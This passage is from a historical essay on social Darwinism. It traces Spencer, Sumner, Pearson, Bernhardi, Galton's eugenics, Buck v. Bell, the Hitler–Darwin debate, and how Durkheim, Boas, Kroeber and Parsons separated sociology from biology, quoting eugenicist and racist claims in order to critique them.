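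Historians have also often repeated a story told by Henry George, who campaigned for a single tax on land. In the story, George asks Edward Youmans, Spencer's leading American disciple, what he proposes to do about political corruption in New York. Youmans answers, "Nothing!" and adds that it is all a matter of evolution. If this is accurate, it is a clear case of someone using evolution to excuse inaction. But George published the story in 1892, about ten years after the conversation and five years after Youmans had died, in a book attacking Spencer for abandoning his earlier views on land. Youmans had written in 1881 that science does not paralyse effort, and that it helps "real progress by checking futile effort". He may well have been more fatalistic in conversation than in print.

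The Supreme Court's reputation for social Darwinism comes largely from one sentence in Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in *Lochner v. New York* (1905): "The Fourteenth Amendment does not enact Mr ..." The case concerned an 1895 New York law that limited bakers' work to ten hours a day and sixty a week. Joseph Lochner, who owned a bakery, was fined for breaking the law, and the Court struck down the limit by five votes to four.

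Justice Peckham's majority opinion did not rely on evolution. He held that the right to buy and sell labour is part of the liberty that the amendment protects, and that the state could restrict it for the sake of health but had not shown that bakers' hours had much to do with health. The doctrine that Holmes attributed to the majority was not evolutionary either. He had in mind a principle about rights from Spencer's *Social Statics*, published in 1851, eight years before the *Origin*, that everyone may do as he likes so long as he leaves others the same liberty. Teaching American History's *Lochner v. New York* argues in its introduction that Holmes himself was the social Darwinist on the Court and that none of his colleagues reasonably fits the label. Its evidence is his later opinion on sterilisation, so the label here means a supporter of eugenics.

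### Pearson and Bernhardi on war

Karl Pearson, a founder of modern statistics, gave a lecture in Newcastle in November 1900, when the Boer War had gone badly for Britain. In the published version, *National Life from the Standpoint of Science*, Pearson (1901) said that history showed only one way of producing a high civilisation, "the struggle of race with race", in which the physically and mentally fitter race survives. As an example, he claimed that African peoples had fought among themselves for thousands of years without interference from whites and had produced nothing comparable to European civilisation.

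The example counts against Pearson's thesis, since on his own account there had been plenty of struggle and no civilisation. He blamed inferior "stock", which he did not believe education could modify. But that makes heredity the explanation, and he would need evidence that African peoples differed from Europeans in their inherited abilities, as opposed to their history, diseases or trade routes. The differences between their societies cannot serve as that evidence, because they are what he set out to explain.

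Pearson did not expect civilised nations to settle their differences mainly by fighting. *National Life* (1901), a summary in New Zealand's Gisborne Times, reports that he predicted a struggle over industrial methods, trade routes and markets. He wanted the nation organised from above for that struggle, with less competition among its citizens and more of its children coming from the "better" stocks. He was a socialist and a nationalist, and he wanted the state to do many things that Sumner wanted it to stop doing. He held to his views, and in 1919, after a war that had killed millions of young men, he reissued the lecture with a new preface.

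The German general Friedrich von Bernhardi made a more direct case for war. In *The Inevitability of War* (1912), he called war "a biological necessity" and argued that only war brings about the selection humanity needs to advance. He claimed that without war, inferior and degenerate races might overpower healthy ones through their numbers and the power of capital.

Bernhardi feared that in peacetime an inferior race could spread through its numbers and capital. This fear is a strange one for a believer in the survival of the fittest, because a race that spread that way would be the fittest for peacetime. He could call it inferior only because he already had another standard of what makes a people healthy, and he wanted war because he expected it to favor the qualities he admired. War may not do so. Darwin had pointed out in the second edition of *The Descent of Man* that conscription exposes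 the finest young men to early death, while the feeble stay at home and marry.

Biology was just one of Bernhardi's arguments. In Project Gutenberg's table of contents for his best-known book, the first chapter moves from the biological necessity of war to the right of conquest, war as a moral obligation, and war from a Christian point of view. An introduction to extracts from Bernhardi (1911), in *Germany and the Next War*, says that his views matched those of extreme nationalists in the Pan-German League, but not the official views of the Kaiser's government or even of the general staff.

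Spencer, by contrast, resented the use of his phrase to justify wars for the English race. Sumner attacked the Spanish-American War in "The Conquest of the United States by Spain" (1898), which the Online Library of Liberty (2017) counts among his most impressive polemics. He argued that the United States had beaten Spain in war and was now adopting Spain's idea of empire. He was outraged at the suggestion that his country had not been great until it fought what he called a "petty three months campaign".

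### Eugenics and the reformers

Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, wanted to improve the human species through selective breeding, as breeders do with horses and dogs. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he traced the families of judges, statesmen, scientists and other eminent men. They had far more eminent relatives than would be expected by chance, and close relatives were eminent more often than distant ones. Galton inferred that people inherit most of their ability. He knew that a judge's son also inherits money, schooling and introductions, but replied that the "nephews" whom popes brought up had similar advantages and seldom achieved as much as the sons of gifted men. The comparison was clever, but he had not carefully measured the advantages or the achievements.

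Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He wanted gifted people to marry early and have large families, and the unfit to have fewer children. He presented the programme as a humane substitute for natural selection, which produces too many creatures and destroys most of them. The programme conflicted with laissez-faire, since, as Leonard points out, nobody who consistently believed in laissez-faire could endorse state control of human breeding.

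Eugenicists worried that selection in modern society was favouring the wrong people. The Fabian Sidney Webb complained in 1907 that a quarter of English parents were producing half of the next generation. On these figures, parents in that quarter had three times as many children each as the others. If children were exact copies of their parents and the rates never changed, the prolific type would make up 50% of the population after one generation, 75% after two and 90% after three. If the parents' faults came from poverty and poor schooling, the inherited make-up of the population would not change. The alarm therefore depended on how much of the behaviour and character eugenicists disliked was hereditary, and they mostly assumed that nearly all of it was.

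President Theodore Roosevelt described the same worry as "the elimination instead of the survival of the fittest". Like Bernhardi, he used "fittest" to mean the people he thought best.

In Leonard's account, the American progressive economists who took up eugenics divided the poor into a deserving group, whom reform should raise up, and the "unemployable", who they said dragged down everyone's wages by working for very little. They put black people, immigrants and people with supposed defects of character or intellect in the second group, and many added women for somewhat different reasons. A legal minimum wage could separate the two groups. If the law sets a minimum of eight dollars a week and an employer thinks a man's work is worth six, the employer will dismiss him or never hire him. Most economists would now count the lost job as a harm, but some of the reformers counted it as a benefit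 because it removed the "unfit" from competition with workers they considered superior.

American social scientists also used selection arguments to oppose immigration. Francis Amasa Walker, the first president of the American Economic Association, thought that the old, hard Atlantic crossing had selected for energy and enterprise. He argued in 1896 that cheap steamships had removed this obstacle and that America was now receiving "beaten men from beaten races". Edward A. Ross added that native workers, undercut by people who would accept a lower standard of living, would have fewer children, a result he called "race suicide". Irving Fisher supported racial quotas, which the Immigration Restriction Act of 1924 imposed, drastically reducing immigration from southern and eastern Europe.

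Unlike Sumner's case for liberty, these arguments fail without their biological claims. If poor workers suffered from bad food and bad schools, the sensible response would be to improve both. A reformer could still have wanted a minimum wage or a limit on immigration for other reasons, as many did, but not to protect the nation's heredity.

Eugenics was popular well beyond the reformers. Leonard finds supporters among conservatives, socialists, feminists and leading geneticists, as well as Margaret Sanger, an anarchist who became a birth-control campaigner. The reformers contributed a state able to act on eugenic ideas. Galton's writings of the 1860s had little effect for a generation, and the historian Diane Paul thinks that eugenic legislation had to wait for the rise of the welfare state. The reformers also believed that disinterested experts should run public policy. Fisher held that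 the world consists of the educated and the ignorant, and that progress requires the educated to dominate the ignorant.

### Buck v. Bell and the number sterilised

In 1924 Virginia passed a law that let the heads of certain state institutions sterilise inmates whose insanity or "imbecility" they believed to be hereditary. The State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded chose to sterilise Carrie Buck, who was eighteen. Her mother lived in the same institution, and the authorities also declared Buck's baby daughter feeble-minded.

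Holmes (1927), in *Buck v. Bell*, upheld the sterilization order, and only one judge dissented. He argued that because a country may ask its best citizens to die for the public welfare, it may ask a smaller sacrifice from those who "sap the strength of the State". He thought a power to compel vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes. He ended this part of the opinion with "Three generations of imbeciles are enough."

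Holmes's reasoning in *Buck v. Bell* depended on a claim about heredity and a principle that society's interests can override a person's control of her own body, but not on natural selection. He accepted the claim about heredity from the legislature and the lower court without examining it, which left Buck with no protection. He had wanted his colleagues in *Lochner* to show the same deference to New York's judgement about bakers, which would have protected workers from long hours.

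The facts were also wrong. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later found that Buck's daughter, the third "generation", had made her school's honour roll before she died at eight. Buck said that she became pregnant when a relative of her foster family raped her, so the pregnancy was not evidence of a hereditary defect either.

After the ruling, other states copied the wording of Virginia's law. According to the introduction to *Buck v. Bell* on the Teaching American History site, thirty-one states eventually had sterilisation programmes, which sterilised almost 70,000 people in total. California, a leading Progressive state, accounted for about 20,000, and North Carolina did not stop until 1977. Sweden, with about a twentieth of the American population, sterilised more than 60,000 people between 1941 and 1975, over 90% of them women. Leonard cites Sweden as evidence that eugenics outlived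 the Nazis and persisted in a model welfare state.

### The dispute over Hitler and Darwin

Germany went much further. A law of July 1933 introduced compulsory sterilisation, and doctors carried out roughly 400,000 operations under it. From 1939 the regime murdered disabled patients, and it later committed genocide against Europe's Jews. Nazi writers presented these policies as applied biology, and Hitler cited American eugenic laws as a precedent. Historians disagree about whether Darwin's ideas help explain these policies at all.

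Mike Hawkins, in *Social Darwinism in European and American Thought* (1997), defines social Darwinism as a world view in which biological laws govern humans as they govern other animals, population pressure produces a struggle for existence, and inherited advantages in this struggle spread. He finds these ideas at the centre of Nazi ideology. The best evidence is the chapter of *Mein Kampf* on nation and race, where Hitler claims that fights over food and mates remove the weak and so lead a species to higher development. Hitler treats compassion for the weak as a revolt against nature.

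Richard Weikart argues in *From Darwin to Hitler* (2004) that Darwinism helped to undermine the belief that every human life has equal worth, and that German biologists, doctors and social theorists then built an ethics that defined the good as whatever improved the race. He says that without Darwinism the Nazis would have lacked the scientific backing that let them think of mass murder as praiseworthy, but he does not say that it was enough to produce the Holocaust. In later work he adds that the Nazi school curriculum taught evolution, including human evolution, and that the regime's leading racial theorists accepted it.

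Robert Richards rejects nearly all of this in the title essay of *Was Hitler a Darwinian?* (2013). Hitler never mentions Darwin in *Mein Kampf*. Richards argues that Hitler's racial theory came from a tradition that included Arthur de Gobineau, who published before the *Origin*, and Houston Stewart Chamberlain, who opposed Darwin's theory. In recorded table talk, Hitler doubted that humans had descended from apes, and under Nazi guidelines from 1935, librarians were to remove books that promoted "primitive Darwinism". Richards also notes that talk of struggle was commonplace and that the German word for evolution, *Entwicklung*, can mean development of any kind.

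Weikart and Richards both have a stake in this dispute beyond the question of Hitler. Weikart is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which campaigns against Darwinian evolution. Richards had earlier written a long defence of Ernst Haeckel, the German Darwinist whom historians most often accuse of preparing the way for Nazism. Neither fact settles the dispute, since others can read the documents for themselves.

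Hawkins and Richards disagree partly because they ask different questions. Hawkins asks whether Hitler's thinking has a certain pattern, regardless of where he picked it up. Richards mostly asks whether Hitler accepted Darwin's theory and took his ideas from it. Hitler seems to have believed, roughly, that races compete, that their traits are hereditary and that the strong ones should replace the weak, while denying that humans and apes share an ancestor. His passages about struggle are too long and too central to dismiss as a figure of speech, so Hawkins looks right about the pattern. It is much harder to trace Hitler's antisemitism to Darwin. Nothing in a theory of selection identifies Jews as an enemy, and German and Austrian politicians had been campaigning against them with religious, economic and nationalist arguments for decades. Richards adds that even if Hitler had been a devoted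 reader of the *Origin*, this would have no bearing on whether Darwin was right.

### Huxley's and Ward's replies

Long before the Nazis, some of Darwin's own supporters denied that nature could serve as a moral guide. T. H. Huxley made the most famous statement of this view in an 1893 lecture at Oxford, published as *Evolution and Ethics*. He called the struggle for existence part of the "cosmic process" and argued that society progresses ethically by "combating" that process, not by imitating it or running away from it.

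Huxley distinguished the fittest from the best. In the introduction he added to *Evolution and Ethics* in 1894, he wrote that the surviving forms of life are those best adapted to the conditions of the time, and are the fittest "in that respect, and only in that respect". In the lecture itself, he remarked that if the northern hemisphere grew cold again, the fittest plants might be lichens and other lowly organisms. He also thought evolution could explain immoral feelings just as well as moral ones. The thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does, so no one can decide whether to act on a feeling just by knowing how it arose.

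Huxley compared civilisation to a garden, where plants flourish that would soon be lost to the wild if the gardener stopped weeding, watering and keeping out the frost. He rejected eugenics, though he saw that the comparison could be used to support it, because gardeners also decide which plants may breed. He doubted that even the keenest judge of character could look over a hundred boys and girls under fourteen and pick out those who were certain to become useful citizens. He also feared that anyone ruthless enough to act on such a choice would destroy the sympathy that holds a society together, much as Darwin had warned in the *Descent*.

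Critics at once asked how people could fight the cosmic process when they were themselves a product of it. Huxley conceded in a note that social life and morality are, strictly speaking, part of evolution. This weakens his argument less than it seems to, because a gardener is also a product of nature and can still prefer roses to nettles and act accordingly. Huxley showed that the standard for preferring one to the other cannot come from survival, but he did not explain where it does come from.

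Lester Ward, a botanist and geologist for the American government who later became a professor of sociology, attacked laissez-faire as inefficient. In "Mind as a Social Factor" (1884) he argued that nature is enormously wasteful, scattering thousands of seeds or eggs for each one that reaches maturity, whereas a farmer plants each seed where it has a good chance of growing. Ward thought competition also keeps living things from reaching their best, because each plant uses much of its strength to hold off its neighbours. Wheat and fruit trees improved greatly once people cleared away their competitors. He concluded that reformers who wanted to learn from nature should notice that people had improved on it wherever they had applied intelligence.

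Ward proposed a system of government he called "sociocracy", in which society would study its own workings and then deliberately direct them. He put public education first because he believed that the lower classes had as much natural ability as the upper ones and lacked only knowledge. His argument counters the claim that competition must be best because it is natural, but it does not show that planners will do better in any particular case. Unlike a farmer, who knows what he wants from his wheat, citizens disagree about what they want from each other. Several of the reformers who shared Ward's faith in scientific legislation used it to support sterilisation and racial quotas.

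Other reformers claimed Darwin for their own side. Bannister describes how Lloyd accused businessmen of misusing Darwin, then found in "Darwinian principles" a scientific basis for the doctrine that no class may hold exclusive property in anything. In Edward Bellamy's socialist utopia *Looking Backward* (1888), women no longer have to marry for money, so they choose the men they admire, and sexual selection improves the race.

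### Yan Fu and the survival of China

Huxley's lecture had its greatest political effect in China, where many readers understood it rather differently from how he meant it. Yan Fu, who had studied at the naval college in Greenwich and taught at the naval academy in Tianjin, translated Huxley's book into classical Chinese after Japan defeated China in 1895. He published it in 1898 as *Tianyan lun*, or *On Evolution*, leaving the word "ethics" out of the title.

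Yan Fu added long commentaries to his Chinese translation of Huxley's *Evolution and Ethics*, and in many of them he defended Spencer against Huxley. He summed up the theory in two short phrases that became slogans, "things contend, heaven selects". He was mainly concerned with competition between peoples. China had lost territory and trade to stronger powers, and he warned that nations that failed to adapt could disappear, as others already had. The historian Benjamin Schwartz argued in *In Search of Wealth and Power* (1964) that Yan also changed Spencer's meaning. Spencer valued individual liberty for its own sake and expected states to shrink, while Yan saw liberty as a way to release people's energies and so strengthen the state.

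The book caused a sensation among educated young people. Hu Shi, later one of China's leading liberal thinkers, remembered that schoolboys wrote essays on the struggle for existence, and that some of his classmates took names from the new vocabulary. He took his own, *Shi*, from the word for "fit".

Yan's readers took evolution as a call to action. Sumner's essay holds that losers have earned their place, whereas in Yan's commentaries a losing nation can still learn what the winners know. Yan and his readers already wanted China to survive. The theory of selection gave no reason for wanting this, but it convinced them that the task was urgent, and they thought it showed them how to go about it.

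### Where the conclusions came from

The claim that competition removes the weak supports a policy only when combined with a judgment about what is valuable. Sumner added that people deserve what they earn, and concluded that the state should not intervene. Bernhardi valued the greatness of Germany. Galton cared most about the quality of the stock and thought natural selection was a cruel and clumsy way of protecting it, while Ward, who cared about the welfare of the weak, saw the wastefulness of natural selection as a reason for planning. Even Hofstadter, whom Leonard quotes, conceded that Darwinism was "a neutral instrument" that could support opposite ideologies.

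Besides their values, Galton, Pearson, Walker and Holmes relied on the factual claim that the poor, or Africans, or Italians, were inferior by inheritance and would stay so whatever anyone did for them. Someone who also wanted a healthy and capable population could reject their policies by doubting this claim. Biologists could in principle have tested it, unlike Sumner's view of what people deserve or Bernhardi's view of Germany, but in the years before 1914 most of them repeated it instead. Politicians who then cited science in support of quotas or sterilisation were often reporting what scientists had told them.

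## The case for separating social science from biology

Galton, Pearson and Walker claimed scientific authority for ranking classes and peoples by heredity. Some social scientists responded by disputing the biology. Others argued that even sound biology could not explain social life, and by the 1930s most American sociologists and anthropologists assumed this. The arguments for this view accumulated over about seventy years and had different targets. Ruling out selection explanations altogether requires showing that customs and institutions do not vary, do not last, or do not survive and spread at different rates because of their characteristics, and few of the arguments were meant to show any of these things.

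### Marx and Engels on the return journey

Karl Marx read the *Origin* in 1860 and told Friedrich Engels that it gave their views a basis in natural history. In June 1862 he wrote to Engels, more sardonically, that Darwin had recognised among animals and plants the English society of his day, with its division of labour, competition, new markets and Malthusian struggle for existence. The comparison was partly fair, because Darwin acknowledged a debt to Malthus, who had been writing about people.

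Engels criticized Darwinists in an 1875 letter to the Russian socialist Pyotr Lavrov. He wrote that they apply a description of market society to nature, then apply it back to history and claim to have proved that competition is an eternal law of human society. The second step adds no evidence, because the description came from society in the first place, but it has a political effect. If competition is a natural law, nobody can abolish the market, whereas Marx and Engels thought the market had developed in particular centuries and could end as feudalism did. Engels also gave a reason to expect human society to differ from nature, which is that animals at most gather their food, while people produce theirs and soon compete for comforts and opportunities as well as survival.

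Engels knew that a theory can borrow from economics and still be true of finches. In *Anti-Dühring* (1878) he defended Darwin against much the same complaint, saying that anyone can see without Malthus's help that nature produces far more seeds and eggs than ever grow up. His argument works against writers who conclude that competition must be permanent because it is natural, including Sumner when he talks of "the system of nature." It does not apply to the hundred firms, whose growth rates would change if the rules of their industry did.

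Marx himself relied on competition between ways of organising production. In the *Communist Manifesto* he and Engels wrote that the bourgeoisie compels all nations to adopt its mode of production "on pain of extinction", and in *Capital* he described large capitals destroying small ones. Both passages come close to selection explanations. But he had no patience with empty ones. In 1870 he mocked the philosopher F. A. Lange for reducing all history to a single natural law that was only a phrase, "struggle for life". Marx objected that using the phrase replaced the work of finding out how people struggled in a given society. His complaint is fair to a good deal of Victorian writing, but a selection explanation can meet it by identifying the variants and showing why some did better.

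Later Marxists separated social science from biology more strictly than Engels had. Hodgson quotes a Soviet philosophical dictionary of 1940 that defined social Darwinism as "an incorrect transference" of the struggle for existence from animals and plants to social relationships. This definition turned Engels's objection to a bad inference into a ban on the subject.

### Durkheim on social causes

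Émile Durkheim, who founded academic sociology in France, defined social facts in *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895) as ways of acting, thinking and feeling that exist outside any individual and exert pressure on him. A Frenchman of the time could refuse to speak French or use francs, but he would have found it hard to talk or trade with other people. Durkheim held that social facts are caused by earlier social facts, and he made it a rule that investigators should not look for the causes in individual minds or bodies.

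Durkheim tested the rule against heredity in *Suicide* (1897). Some writers claimed that Germans had a racial tendency to kill themselves, and Switzerland offered a test because it has Catholic and Protestant cantons in both its French-speaking and German-speaking regions. The Catholic cantons had almost the same suicide rate whichever language their people spoke. Rates in the Protestant cantons were several times higher, and they were higher among French speakers than among German speakers, which is the reverse of what the racial theory predicts. Catholic families and officials may have concealed some suicides, so Durkheim probably exaggerated the effect of religion. But concealment by Catholics does not weaken the case against the racial theory, because he compared the language groups within each religion.

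Interviewed in *Why Did Sociology Declare Independence From Biology (And Can They Be Reunited)?* (Wilson, 2016), the sociologist Russell Schutt describes Durkheim's dissertation, *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), as largely a critique of Spencer. Durkheim argued that in larger and more complex societies people "free themselves increasingly from the dominance of the organism" and depend on social causes instead. He also held that human society starts from altruism, not egoism. According to Schutt, many early sociologists had accepted Spencer's view that Darwin's theory leaves room only for selfishness. They saw altruism in every society, so they abandoned biology. They had misunderstood Darwin, whose account of tribes in *The Descent of Man* was meant to explain self-sacrifice.

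Durkheim's rule excludes any explanation of an institution by the inherited traits of the people who have it. It allows explanations by selection among institutions, because the competing institutions and the market or electorate in which they compete are all social facts. Durkheim came close to such an explanation in the *Division of Labour*, where he argued that as population grows denser, people in the same trade compete harder and escape by specialising, much as different species can share a wood by eating different things. He credited this reasoning to Darwin, though it describes adaptation more than selection, since most of the losers change trades. He also warned that a functional explanation is incomplete, because showing that a practice is useful does not show how it came about.

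Wilson, a biologist and a leading advocate of group selection, thinks Durkheim's separation makes sense on Darwinian grounds. If human genes and psychology permit a wide range of customs, an investigator can often predict customs from the pressures that shape them, without considering genes or psychology. Turner, Schutt and Keshavan (2020), in *Biology and American Sociology, Part II*, propose a programme compatible with Durkheim's rule, in which sociology is equally independent but keeps selection. They distinguish selection among social structures from selection among genes, and say that people often direct social selection deliberately, so it can work much faster than blind selection.

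### Boas against stages and fixed types

Franz Boas, a German-born anthropologist at Columbia University, criticized Tylor and Morgan's stages. Their evidence came from the comparative method, in which an anthropologist collected similar customs from all over the world, assumed that each had the same origin everywhere, arranged them from simple to complex, and read the arrangement as history. In "The Limitations of the Comparative Method of Anthropology" (1896), Boas pointed out that this works only if a custom always has the same cause, and often it does not. Some peoples wear masks to deceive spirits, and others wear them to commemorate the dead or to act in plays. In some places clans formed when separate groups joined together, and in others when one group broke up. A geometric pattern may be a picture of an animal that generations of copyists simplified, or it may come from the technique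 of weaving. If the same custom can arise in several ways, finding it in two societies does not show that both have passed through the same stage.

Borrowing makes the problem worse. When Tylor presented a table of marriage and descent customs among about 350 peoples in 1889, Galton asked how many of the cases were independent. If thirty neighbouring tribes share a custom because they copied it from one of them, they provide roughly one piece of evidence. Boas's remedy was to study a custom in detail within one tribe, alongside the rest of that tribe's culture, and then map its distribution among the neighbours.

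This seriously damaged stage theory. It also sets a standard that many selection explanations fail, since anyone who says a custom spread because it helped people survive should know where it came from and who copied it. But a custom that passes from tribe to tribe is still a variant that people retain and spread. Ritchie and Veblen would have needed evidence like Boas's maps, and they mostly lacked it.

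His other famous contribution was about the human body. Anthropologists of the time sorted Europeans into races largely by the cephalic index, the width of the head divided by its length, times 100. A head 15 centimetres wide and 19 long has an index of about 79. Anthropologists trusted the index because they believed it hardly changed from one generation to the next.

For the United States Immigration Commission, Boas and his assistants measured nearly 18,000 immigrants and children of immigrants in New York between 1908 and 1910. The main groups included Bohemians, Hungarians, Poles, Scots, southern Italians and east European Jews. Boas compared children born in Europe with children born in New York to parents from the same group. The Jewish children born in New York had somewhat longer heads than those born in Europe, and the Sicilian children had somewhat rounder ones. The differences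 were typically a point or two on the cephalic index, or a few millimetres on an average head, and they tended to be larger the longer the mother had been in the country before the birth.

Boas published his raw measurements in 1928, so others could check his work. In 2002 Corey Sparks and Richard Jantz reanalysed them and reported that birthplace had a very small effect compared with ethnic origin, and that head form was highly heritable. The following year Clarence Gravlee and colleagues found in their own analysis that American-born children differed from European-born ones in most of the groups, as Boas had said. The two results are compatible because the groups differed from one another by much more than any of them changed. Boas was therefore wrong to suggest that they were converging on a uniform American type, but he was right that the cephalic index shifts with surroundings, which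 was enough to undermine the claim that it was a permanent mark of race.

The head study has no direct bearing on minds. Boas reasoned that if even the skull responds to surroundings, nobody should assume that mental traits are fixed. This is a sensible caution, but it proves nothing about any particular trait. The study has no bearing on customs either, since they do not depend on the shape of the head.

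### Kroeber and the flying machine

Alfred Kroeber, a student of Boas who taught at Berkeley, made the most general argument for treating culture as a separate subject. In "The Superorganic" (1917) he compared how birds and people came to fly. The ancestors of birds took countless generations and gave up a pair of limbs. People built a flying machine within a few years, kept both arms, and did not change what their children inherited. He made the same point with the example of a baby born to French parents and raised by a Chinese family, who would grow up speaking Chinese as well as any of the neighbours and knowing no French.

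Large changes in culture therefore need no change in heredity, as a rough calculation illustrates. Breeders estimate how much a trait will change in one generation by multiplying the heritable share of its variation by the gap between the average parent and the average of the whole generation. Suppose half the variation in some mental ability is heritable. To raise its average by one standard deviation in two generations (roughly the gap between an average person and someone who just makes the top sixth), the parents in each generation would have to average a full standard deviation above their generation as a whole, as they would if only the top 38% had children. Japan had no steam navy in 1853 and destroyed a Russian fleet in 1905, about two generations later. No selection close to that strength took place in between.

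Kroeber extended the argument to genius. Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, and in 1900 three botanists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance within months of each other. Kroeber thought that if one of them had died young, the discovery would have come anyway, because the knowledge it depended on was already in place. The linguist Edward Sapir replied in 1917 that this gave far too little weight to individuals.

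Heredity that stayed the same cannot explain why Japan changed, but it can help explain what Japan shares with everywhere else, such as a capacity for language that puppies lack. Heredity has also changed in some historical periods. Turner and colleagues cite the ability to digest milk as an adult, which spread among peoples who had taken up dairy farming. Kroeber's 1915 slogan, "Heredity cannot be allowed to have acted any part in history," quoted in the First Things review *Domesticating Darwin*, goes well beyond what his examples support.

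Nothing in Kroeber's case counts against selection among cultural variants. For example, early aviators tried many designs, most of which crashed or never left the ground, and later builders copied the few that flew. Lloyd Morgan had made Kroeber's main point two decades earlier, and Veblen had already applied selection to institutions. Kroeber showed that the variants are in habits, tools and books.

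### New departments and an old war

Sociologists also had professional reasons for separation. Sumner taught the first course in the subject at Yale in 1875, the University of Chicago founded the first department in 1892, and the American Sociological Society began in 1905. Charles Horton Cooley, one of its early presidents, recalled that nearly everyone who took up sociology between about 1870 and 1890 did so "at the instigation of Spencer". Sociologists therefore had to explain why their discipline was not a branch of biology. Many of them were also reformers, and Sumner's reputation hurt them. After he gave a talk in 1883, *The New York Times* ran an editorial against "the selfish sciences". Schutt told Wilson that for most American sociologists there seemed "little to gain and much to lose" in a connection with biology.

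Economists were also defining the limits of their discipline. Hodgson recounts in *Marshall, Schumpeter and the Shifting Boundaries of Economics and Sociology* that, following Lionel Robbins's 1932 essay, they redefined economics as the science of choice and left values and ends to sociologists. Neither subject, so defined, included heredity. Scholars may have welcomed the arguments of Durkheim and Kroeber because they wanted a separate field of their own, but that motive has no bearing on whether the arguments are sound.

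Many American psychologists weakened psychology's link with biology by adopting behaviourism, the programme that John B. Watson launched in 1913. Watson proposed to study only observable behaviour and how training shapes it. In the 1920s he boasted that he could train any healthy infant to become a doctor, a lawyer, a beggar or a thief, regardless of ancestry. He admitted that he was going beyond his facts, but added that his opponents had been doing so for thousands of years. Behaviourists played down heredity, but they still drew conclusions about people from experiments on rats and pigeons. They also studied a process that loosely resembles selection, in which an animal learning by trial and error repeats the acts that bring food and drops the ones that don't.

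The First World War added a moral argument. In 1918 the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry argued that people had used ideas of racial superiority and natural conflict to justify the war. Hodgson reports that Perry attacked every association between biology and the social sciences. Perry complained that Darwinian reasoning about society was circular and tended to favour "the cruder and more violent forms of struggle", because violence looks more clearly biological than something like persuasion. Bernhardi and Kropotkin both fit this observation. Bernhardi thought of war first, and Kropotkin had to argue at length that a blizzard was part of the struggle for existence.

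The sociologist Erville Woods agreed in 1920 that his colleagues had borrowed extravagantly from biology. He thought the attempt to base "an ethics of rapacity and greed" on what people "ignorantly called social Darwinism" was worse than the bad analogies. Hodgson compares the remedy that Perry and Woods favoured to ending all conversation because some people tell lies. The comparison is a little unfair, because a person may reasonably stop listening to someone who has lied to him often enough, and in 1918 the harm from listening was recent. But that is a precaution, and it leaves open whether any given selection explanation is true.

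### Parsons extends the ban

None of the arguments so far excludes a theory like Veblen's, in which habits of thought compete and nobody's heredity matters. Talcott Parsons of Harvard, who became the most influential American sociologist of the century, excluded it in passing. His *Economics and Sociology* (1932) was about the Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall, but in a survey of English social thought it mentioned "the application of Darwinian concepts of variation and selection to social evolution". In a footnote, Parsons called this line of thought "Social Darwinism" without naming anyone who held it, linked it to the "scientific" side of natural law doctrines, and objected that "its emphasis is on the inexorability of social determinism".

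Earlier critics had used the label "social Darwinism" for doctrines about race, war or the market. Parsons defined it by method alone, so his definition covers Ritchie's study of customs and Veblen's study of institutions as well as Bernhardi's case for war. Few people applied the definition consistently. In 1954 the economist A. W. Coats did call Veblen's position an extreme form of social Darwinism, but Hodgson finds this unusual and suspects that Veblen's socialist sympathies generally protected him from the label. In 1934 the sociologist Read Bain had praised Veblen as "the Darwin of economics" and contrasted him with the social Darwinists, who he said worked by "specious analogy". The definition in Parsons's footnote removes this distinction between good and bad uses of Darwin.

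Parsons explained his reasoning a little further in an article of 1934 and in his first book. He described an action as having an end that the actor wants, means, conditions the actor can't change, and norms that guide the actor's choice. The tradition he called "positivistic" tried to explain conduct with the methods of physical science. In its radical form, he argued, it treats the conditions, meaning heredity and the non-human environment, as decisive and leaves no role for ends and norms. Selection seems to fit this description, because if the environment determines which practices last, it hardly matters what anyone was trying to achieve.

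This argument has some merit. In the example of the hundred firms, the practice spreads whatever the managers believe about it. But people's ends can enter a selection explanation in two places. They can be among the things that vary, as when some owners refuse on principle to dump waste in the river and others don't. They can also be part of what selects, as when customers boycott the polluters or voters have them fined. Keller (1915), one of the few people who had done what Parsons described, recognized this. Whatever its faults, *Societal Evolution* does not portray people as helpless. It has a chapter on "automatic" selection, followed by two on "rational selection", which means selection by deliberate choice.

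Parsons could have taken a better argument from the Italian economist and sociologist Vilfredo Pareto. In another footnote of 1932, Parsons claimed that Pareto, Marshall and Max Weber had all repudiated social Darwinism. Hodgson rightly complains that he cited no passages, and Marshall in fact admired Spencer. Pareto, though, had discussed the doctrine in his 1916 treatise on sociology. He allowed that societies with hopeless institutions perish, but he thought that this only sets outer limits, within which institutions can take many forms for other reasons. If so, selection can explain why no nation abolishes farming, but not why one has a king and another a president. That would be an important restriction, but whether it holds depends on how tightly competition constrains a particular kind of institution. Since that has to be established case by case, Pareto's argument gives no reason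 to reject selection explanations in advance.

Parsons (1937) opened *The Structure of Social Action* with a question from the historian Crane Brinton: "Who now reads Spencer?" Parsons agreed that Spencer's ideas were dead, and argued that they had fallen victim to Spencer's own god, Evolution, in this case the evolution of scientific theory. He listed the beliefs that had died: that history runs in a straight line towards modern industry and beyond, that individuals who pursue their own interests will satisfy everyone's wants as far as possible if nobody interferes, and that religion began as primitive error and science would replace it.

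This list omits variation and selection, so a reader could reject all three beliefs and still accept Spencer's argument that war favours societies under a single command. The first charge also oversimplifies Spencer, who denied any uniform ascent. The rest of the book traces how Marshall, Pareto, Durkheim and Weber, from different traditions, arrived at what Parsons called a voluntaristic theory of action, in which ends and norms help explain what people do. He counted this convergence as evidence for the theory. It may be, but a good theory of why people act is compatible with an account of which practices survive once people have acted.

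Hodgson thinks Parsons's motives were academic, not political. In his account, Parsons wanted to rebuild American sociology on European foundations, which meant demoting the Americans who had dabbled in Darwin, including both Ward, who opposed eugenics, and Ross, who supported it. This explanation is convincing for the 1932 footnote but may be too neat for *The Structure of Social Action*. Parsons had taken his doctorate at Heidelberg and wrote the book while the Nazis were in power in Germany, so he could hardly have thought about biology and society without thinking about the Nazis.

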